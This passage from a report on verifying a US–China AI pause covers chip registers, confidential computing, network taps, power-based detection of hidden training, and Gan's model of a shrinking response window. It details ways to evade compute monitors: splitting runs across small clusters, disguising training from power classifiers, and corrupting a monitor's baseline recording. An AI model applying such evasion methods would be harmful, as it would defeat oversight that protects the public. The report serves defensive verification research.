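A 1% error would hide about two and a half times the capacity of Horinger. A 5% error would hide more than half the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

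This is the worst case, because many of the missing chips would be broken, scattered among small companies or lost through clerical mistakes. A single site with 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200 megawatts, and satellites would probably find it. Much of the stock should also be easy to declare, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. If those five companies declared all their chips and the register missed 5% of everyone else's, 290,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. This assumes the US government doesn't help the companies hide chips, and Chinese officials might not believe that.

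Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to their owners, but *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch has identified the sites of only 15%. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government with legal powers should do much better.

How accurately inspectors must count chips depends on the compute limit. 1,000 hidden chips would hardly matter under a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but under the draft's 10²⁴ limit they could complete a prohibited run in about a month. A register would have to include 99.995% of the world's chips to leave no more than 1,000 hidden. A lower limit gives more protection if dangerous abilities appear earlier than expected, but it makes counting far harder.

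### Chips that are already sold or smuggled

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new production would not be enough, even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Even if the world had 100 million chips, 200,000 hidden ones could do a banned run in hours.

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If the true number is near the top of that range, these chips alone could cause a 5% error in the count, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

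Scher and colleagues would look for the chips by running sting operations and watching the repair trade. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, including broken ones, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored sites. These measures should work reasonably well against companies and smugglers but would do little against a government hiding its own chips. *How to Catch a GPU* does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

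If monitors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually wear out. But algorithmic progress could make the remaining chips more useful.

### Chinese factories

The argument that monitors need to watch only a few factories is weaker for China, which is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips. As a leading member of the coalition, China would have to let monitors into its factories or stop making AI chips there.

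*How to Catch a GPU* describes building a secret factory for the most advanced chips as infeasible today and probably for some years to come, because such factories are too large and complex. It would be easier if less advanced chips were enough for a violation. Even then, the factory would be easier to find than the small data centres inspectors would also be looking for.

Inspectors would find it harder to establish how many chips the known factories made before the monitors arrived. Estimates of Huawei's output vary depending on which input analysts count, so outsiders have no reliable figure to compare with a declaration. Inspectors could get the number from factory records, but only if they could be confident that the records were genuine and complete.

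Ansari also warns that chip-making may not stay concentrated long enough to introduce chips that count their own operations, which would make monitoring easier. He cites estimates that these chips need between 18 months and four years of development and another four years to come into wide use. He thinks the period in which a few manufacturers could be made to adopt them may last only about that long.

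### Many small clusters

A state could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days without exceeding the draft's 16-chip limit at any site by dividing 1,000 H100s among 63 sites. This would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is very little for a government. The draft forbids owners from networking small clusters for a joint task, but inspectors could enforce this only if they discovered that the clusters were connected.

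Training over long distances would be slower, though developers are getting better at it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. At 6 FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, training a model of that size on a trillion fragments would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventeenth of the draft's ban threshold. The largest models need far more, but the threshold is low enough that a training run could break the ban without matching them.

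Scher and colleagues reply that governments would monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and could lower the limit to eight chips. They admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, so a lower limit would mainly increase the number of sites that inspectors couldn't find.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules for data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, even if distributed training works well. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. The two groups differ partly because Scher and colleagues would accept foreign inspectors with continuous physical access and would switch off chips where checks failed, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that even military and intelligence agencies could accept.

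### When a threshold goes out of date

A fixed limit on training weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ does now. That is below the draft's approval threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in three days. If the factor were ten, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ after two years. These figures assume that small runs benefit as much as large ones, which may be too pessimistic.

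Developers can also get better results from a model without a larger training run. Ansari lists two ways to do this that the draft's limits may not cover: training a small model to imitate a larger one, and letting a finished model use more compute for each answer.

The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the lower limits. But each reduction would make smaller clusters dangerous, and those are the hardest to find, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods. Approved runs could use only methods on an official list, and inspectors would interview AI researchers and track where they worked.

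Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so keeping track of them might be feasible. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But that centre offered scientists work they wanted, while the draft agreement would forbid AI researchers to continue theirs. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed, and that the agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

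## Could a state prove what its chips are used for without revealing secrets?

Even a perfect register of chips wouldn't show what the chips compute. Suppose inspectors know about a cluster of 100,000 chips, and its owner says it uses them only to serve customers and do some military work. The owner has to show that it isn't using any of them for a forbidden training run, without letting a rival see model weights, customers' data or the military work.

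Harack and colleagues call the ideal solution verifiable confidential computing. A rival would learn only whether every computation followed the agreed rules, so proving compliance would no longer make a state less secure. They expect every real system to fall short, but think engineers could come close with either security features inside the chips or separate devices that record network traffic.

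### Security features inside the chips

Nvidia's H100 already supports confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the company that owns the machine. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its control software has a valid digital signature. It then runs the customer's program in a protected area and issues a signed report on its state for another processor to check.

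In principle, a developer could use such reports to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. Ansari thinks this use still needs research. A large training run uses thousands of chips, but the H100's version doesn't cover work spread across several chips. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will cover such work. Researchers have also repeatedly broken SGX, a similar feature in Intel's processors.

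Other proposals would add new parts to the chip, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations, or a switch that stops the chip unless regulators keep renewing its licence. These parts would be small. One design uses blocks of about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. But nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors leave too little room for defences against tampering. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them.

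All these methods require rivals to trust each other's chip makers. China would have to believe that Nvidia hadn't given American agencies a backdoor into its chips, and the United States would have to believe reports signed by Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Ansari argues that even a government could not tamper with thousands of chips one by one, but it could hide a function in the design and so in every chip the factory makes. He suggests that, as with nuclear safeguards, chips may not have to resist every attack if attacks leave traces that inspectors can find later.

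### Recording network traffic

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices. They estimate that engineers could design and install them in as little as several months, while a new feature in AI chips would take years to spread. A recording device doesn't need the most advanced circuits, so the two states could make it together in an older factory.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device of this kind for the connection between a data centre and the outside world:

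1. Taps on the cables copy everything that enters or leaves.
2. The device turns the traffic into hashes and adds the time. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the data.
3. The verifying state later picks some of the fingerprints.
4. The owner has to produce the matching data and show that its declared work accounts for them.

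By the time the owner learns which records its rival has picked, it can no longer rewrite them.

Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres, and that taps can also record traffic inside the building. A tap at the entrance would capture little of a training run inside until someone moved the finished weights. Taps between the chips would capture much more but would also handle far more secret data.

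The states don't have to trust each other's AI chips, but they do have to trust the taps and be sure that no cable bypasses them. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors from both sides examine all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. The individual technologies are mature, but the researchers admit that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale.

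### Re-running random samples

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record is true. Checking whether it is true requires repeating some of the computation. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together, where neither can read the data. The owner would send in the program and data, and the facility would check them against the fingerprints, repeat the computation and report only whether it complied with the rules.

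During training, developers could regularly save the model's weights and record which data they use next. A checker could start from one saved copy, repeat the training on the recorded data and see whether the result matches the next copy. Ansari judges that such methods still need research before regulators can rely on them.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a test for a model in use. The provider declares which model it runs, how precise its arithmetic is, and the settings and random numbers it uses to choose each word. The checker then runs the declared model over a recorded prompt and answer, and measures how closely the answer matches the model's predictions. Results vary slightly even when the provider is honest, because of small numerical differences between computers, so the test has to distinguish this noise from the effects of a different model or setting.

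Checking every declared segment would take about as much compute as the original work, but a small sample may be enough. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because each check has a 99% chance of missing and the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is true whether the owner has declared 100,000 segments or 100 million.

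| Share of segments that are false | How often a check recognises a false segment | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Always | 95% |
| 1% | Half the time | 78% |
| 0.1% | Always | 26% |
| 0.1% | Half the time | 14% |

The calculation assumes that the verifying state picks segments at random and that the owner commits to its records before learning which segments will be checked. It also assumes that honestly reported segments always pass. If one in 1,000 of them failed, the verifying state would wrongly accuse an honest owner in 26% of 300-segment inspections.

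The most important assumption is that the declared segments cover everything the chips did. If a training run isn't in the records, no amount of checking those records will reveal it.

If the assumptions held, a 95% chance of detection in each period would be enough for a deal in every row of the earlier table based on Coe and Vaynman's model. Whether false reporting about 1% of a site's computing matters depends on the size of run the deal limits. Under the earlier central assumptions about Huawei's Horinger site, 1% of its capacity could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 days, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 66 years. A low limit would therefore require many more checks.

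MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to reduce how much hardware the two sides have to trust. Powerful chips would re-run the work in rooms with no outside connection. Much simpler devices would compare the results and control what information leaves, and only these devices would have to be secure.

This approach is at the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo reports no results from either project, and it has an interest in presenting the field as promising.

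### Telling training from use by power consumption

Power measurements could reveal work that is missing from the records. Training a model, unlike running it, updates its weights, and each update briefly lowers the chips' power draw.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from sensors built into the chips to detect training. Their method was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it detected the best-disguised training only 43% of the time. A more basic weakness is that the owner's software reads these sensors, so a dishonest owner could make up the readings or replay old ones.

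In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

They then recorded training in four disguises, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the remaining one only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised that rate to at least 98%.

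A classifier may still fail against a disguise that nobody has thought of. To address this, the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

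The main weakness of this method is the recording that the monitor learns from. If the owner trains a model while inspectors record the supposedly permitted work, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work that it should flag. Even a recording of only permitted work needs to cover several days, because monitors that learned from short recordings on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

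These results come from very small tests. Both studies used a single H200 hosted by Amodo, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. The tests covered ordinary fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, which is harder to distinguish from use. Inspectors would also face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour if 100,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours.

A single power meter for a whole building would be much simpler. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging data, so the building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The method needs only two readings a second, and in five-minute simulations it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm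 rate of 1%.

The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day Kimpson and colleagues still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

If each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day gave an independent chance of detection, almost no run would escape. Up to 13% did, which suggests that some runs stay hard to detect however long the monitoring lasts, although a stricter rule against false alarms also contributed. More importantly, all the power data came from a computer model, which may leave out much of what happens in a real building. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use could also set off the alarm.

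### How much hidden work could a meter miss?

Every operation uses energy, so power readings should put an upper limit on how much work a state could hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on Nvidia A100 chips and found that the limit was loose.

With 16-bit arithmetic, one operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The verifying state has to allow for the higher figure to avoid accusing honest owners. If the declared work uses the lower figure, the owner has 1.09 trillionths of a joule per operation available for hidden work. A hidden operation can use as little as about 0.51 trillionths, so the owner could run roughly two for each declared operation without exceeding the allowance, as long as the chip had time to do them.

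In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can be higher than 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a theoretical ceiling, and in their own tests Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The ceiling falls as the verifying state learns more:

| What the verifying state knows, with each row adding to the ones above | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
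|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work would use at least as much energy per operation as parts of a real AI model | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for the power that isn't used for computing | 0.059 |

Every row below the top one also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. If inspectors don't know the clock speed, re-running the work lowers the ceiling only to about 1. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would want to run, so inspectors couldn't simply measure it.

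Even the lowest ceiling would leave room for violations of a strict limit. If it applied to Horinger, hidden work could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within days but would take years to reach 10²⁷. Power meters therefore work better with traffic records and random checks.

### How soon could states rely on these methods?

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions in their July 2025 report:

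- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithmic progress is rapid.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may cover even that secret work.

They then judged which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Now | After five years |
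|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons are harder than data centres because they move around and their details are especially sensitive.

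The assumptions make the technical task harder but are less pessimistic about politics. The proposals require states to let rivals inspect and continuously monitor all the relevant hardware, and require security that can withstand a major intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues say that their optimistic predictions depend on political will. The 2026 experiments suggest that separate instruments can reveal a lot about a single chip, but none tested the whole system on a large cluster.

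Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms is more cautious. States could already use physical inspections, cloud companies' records and rough power monitoring, but the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips and proofs of training, are the least mature. This doesn't directly contradict Harack and colleagues, because Ansari mainly rates what exists, while they ask what a serious effort could achieve. They also prefer devices outside the chip, whereas many of his least mature mechanisms require changes to the chip itself.

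### Limits on research

Chip monitoring could also miss small experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which considers how states could verify a ban on such research, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, which Scher also worked on, would let anyone keep twice that capacity outside monitored sites.

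Larger experiments would be easier to detect. Researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

Inspectors could also monitor the scarce experts, perhaps tens of thousands of people by Scher's estimate, but automated research would make this less effective. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than people, so a secret project might need only chips and a capable model. However, monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to people.

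Scher lists 28 measures, some of which prevent forbidden research rather than verify its absence. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding secret projects. One model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

Laboratories that declare themselves would face closer supervision. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. An AI system could check all the laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would have to be sure that it was given all the code and that nobody could fool it.

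Scher also proposes that inspectors look for forbidden research by reviewing the training code on all large known clusters. A secret group might discover a better training method on a few chips but would need a large cluster to make full use of it, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of such research. This wouldn't work against a group with its own hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

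The case for these measures rests mainly on precedents from other fields, and some of those are weak. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand short-notice inspections, but none has ever done so. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on the most capable AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. He is also unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify.

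### Would the checks reveal too much?

Checks on chips could be fairly unintrusive if they worked as designed, because the verifying state would see little more than fingerprints and a verdict. But the instruments could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and have reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity.

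Taking readings less often might reduce the risk of revealing secrets. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, and a building-level meter could manage with far fewer. But none of these studies tested how many secrets the slower recording would still reveal.

The neutral data centre needs a model's weights to re-run its work, so a single break-in could expose both sides' most valuable secrets. States could delay submitting sensitive work until the information was less valuable to a rival, but cheating would then take longer to detect. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it.

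Limits on research are harder to check without revealing secrets. An auditor who can recognise a new training method can also remember it, and Scher notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. Automated code review could keep the details from the auditor, but both states would then have to trust the AI doing the review.

Scher warns that governments could also misuse the same powers at home, for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A government might let a rival meter its power cables long before it let the rival's auditors into its laboratories.

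## How long could a verified pause last?

Even if the two governments let inspectors in and the instruments worked, discovering a rival's breakout would help a state only if it had time to respond before the breakout became decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty. The assessment treated having countermeasures ready in time as separate from collecting information and judging how much any cheating mattered. Gan models the time available to respond to an AI breakout, called the response window, and finds that it shrinks even while both sides comply.

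### Plan A

Gan's test case is Plan A, the subject of the scenario *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under shared limits until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there for five years, and restart in 2040.

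In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the deal would work. As in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the two governments would track new chips and bring nearly all existing ones into data centres the other side could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would also have to publish their training methods, and if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity its rival had added since signing.

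The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, 1.5% is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months under the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips. The estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if a decisive advantage requires far more than one very large training run.

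Alexander doesn't expect the deal to last indefinitely. New START has lapsed, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few scattered machines. Plan A is therefore meant to give AI systems at the level of top experts enough time to help make their successors safe.

### What a leader could do alone

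The United States could also pause without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at 4–8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. China's progress would slow as it caught up, because much of it comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms, and there would be less left to copy.

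Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeps pace with the leader, with 20% of its progress coming from its own research and 80% from copying, which Gan calls diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower continues at full pace at first. By the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion has halved and its pace has fallen to 60%. Near the end, it is moving at only 20% of its original pace. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

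ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Here *u* is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 0.13. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up, which is twice the raw lead.

Gan's full simulation also lets research speed up as compute grows and AI improves. To match the AI Futures Project's estimates of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly, and the figure is only as reliable as those two estimates.

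A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead by using at least 0.86% of its compute to improve its models, compared with 50% at full speed. But in the simulation, a domestic rule that caps the risk in any month raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most when its AI is nearly as capable as top experts and therefore most dangerous. This gives the follower, which takes no such precautions, time to catch up.

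The simulation covers the period from when AI automates software engineering for AI research to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions that this period would last 18 months at full speed and that the leader's programme alone would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the combined risk from both countries.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
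|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A mutual pause of 12 months leaves a risk of 27%, little better than a unilateral pause. But a mutual pause can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader, and at 36 months the risk falls to 2.3%. Both figures apply only if the first state to finish can make its rival's AI safe or stop its development. If it can't, even a two-year pause leaves a risk of 79%, largely because the follower does less safety research.

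### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to pause and keep their word. The payoffs to each are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control over the resulting AI. The countries share control equally unless one completes a breakout that the other doesn't answer, in which case that country gets all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's payoff from a mutual pause is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while the payoff from an unanswered breakout is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the country that breaks out.

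Without monitoring, the two countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and both advance. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. Its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to restart is credible. Restarting reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

Let *m* be the average number of alarms per month that a secret programme would trigger, and *w* the response window in months. If alarms come at random, the chance that none comes in time is *e*⁻ᵐʷ. A country has no reason to cheat if

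3.2*e*⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0(1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ) ≤ 2.5

which means that *e*⁻ᵐʷ must be no more than 1.5/2.2. The least monitoring that deters a breakout is therefore

*m* = ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*

With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 alarms a month, or one every 31 months on average. A chance of only about 32% of detection within the window is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater who succeeds gains 0.7 over a mutual pause, while one who gets caught loses 1.5.

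But an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared its rival might miscalculate, or might value control of AI more than Gan assumes, would probably want that chance to be much lower. Reducing it to 10% would require monitoring six times as intensive.

The cost of monitoring limits how much of it the two sides will do. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, where *m* is the number of alarms a month. Neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, alarms a month. Even if both spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

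### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue to add chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research capacity doubles every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same capability with more compute, so it catches up sooner. That leaves less time to detect the breakout, so monitoring has to be more intensive and costs more.

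| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Alarms needed per month | Cost to each side (gain from pausing: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Deterring a breakout cancels out the gain from pausing when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months. From then on, both countries could still deter a breakout, but they would be better off racing. The gap between their models would be the same as on the first day, so satellites or inspectors could not detect the change from it.

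The agreement fails sooner if the response takes time to organise. A one-month delay between the alarm and the restart moves the failure from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until at least month 31.8. After that, Gan's game no longer applies, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme started then could catch up. At the original monitoring cost, scheduling an earlier restart could protect the agreement in the same way. A pause of about 25 months would end before a secret programme started after month 18.9 could catch up, though Gan does not calculate the payoffs for that case.

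Plan A's pause would last 60 months, but compute would grow more slowly during it than Gan assumes. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites the plan's forecast that compute will grow by 0.1–0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. In the middle of that range, compute would grow tenfold over the pause. In Gan's example, cooperation fails after compute has grown about ninefold. By this rough comparison, cooperation would fail near the end of the pause if growth were mid-range, but would comfortably outlast the pause if growth were at the bottom of the range.

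Forethought, a research group, is more worried about the growth in compute before and during the pause. Under Plan A, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and about 100 times as much again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Detection that took several days could come too late.

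Gan assumes weaker returns to compute, so that a tenfold increase makes research only about three times as fast. Even so, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would make research 100 times as fast. Whether the window lasts months or days therefore depends less on this rate than on how much compute has accumulated and how capable the AI is when a country breaks out.

### Why closer rivals have less time

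A follower that relies more on its own research catches up faster, because diffusion from the leader slows as the gap closes but the follower's own research does not. If diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, a follower that is six months behind catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only 2.5 months. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least start an agreement.

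If the two countries' models are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one country ahead. The response window depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement can't start. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of such progress, the agreement can last 12.4 months.

This is a problem for Plan A because the plan would make the United States and China more equal. Forethought reports that in 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. Public research would also help China catch up in algorithms. In Gan's model, a follower that has half the leader's compute and doesn't rely on copying must be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to start.

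A follower closer to equal with the leader might also have more reason to sign. Alexander expects China to accept the deal partly because it is currently losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. In Gan's example, if the leader could expect 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only 10.8 months. So although greater equality shortens the window, it may also make a government more willing to keep its word.

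### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The payoffs are also based on milder risks than the simulation produces. With the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous that a leader who discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months, enough safety research has accumulated to make the threat credible, and cooperation can be sustained until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but pausing offers so little benefit that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months.

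The 18.9-month figure is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan's more robust result is that the window shrinks if compute grows while capability stands still. This holds for any positive growth rate, although how fast the window shrinks depends on the inputs.

Being overtaken also might not be decisive. In the simulation, if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower passes the leader's frozen models but then has nothing left to copy. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something lasting before then.

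Gan's model, like Coe and Vaynman's, has no false alarms. If every false alarm ended the pause, and false alarms came at random once every three years on average, 63% of three-year pauses would end early. Governments could wait for more evidence, but that would use up part of the window.

Gan also assumes that each government decides only once per review. A country that starts a secret advance can't change its mind, and the model leaves out later punishment or renegotiation. Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, since a cheater would also lose the benefits of future agreements. But even a deal that works in theory only turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both sides still race if each expects the other to.

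The cost of monitoring covers only resources, so it omits the transparency-security trade-off. If the security losses from inspections grew in proportion to monitoring, they could be added to its cost. An agreement could then start only if they raised that cost by less than about 74%. Governments that fear inspections might well estimate a larger increase, especially if they had to open their most advanced laboratories.

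Plan A depends on a harsher response to cheating than restarting research. Forethought describes how the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival regularly sent them a coded message. If one country cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

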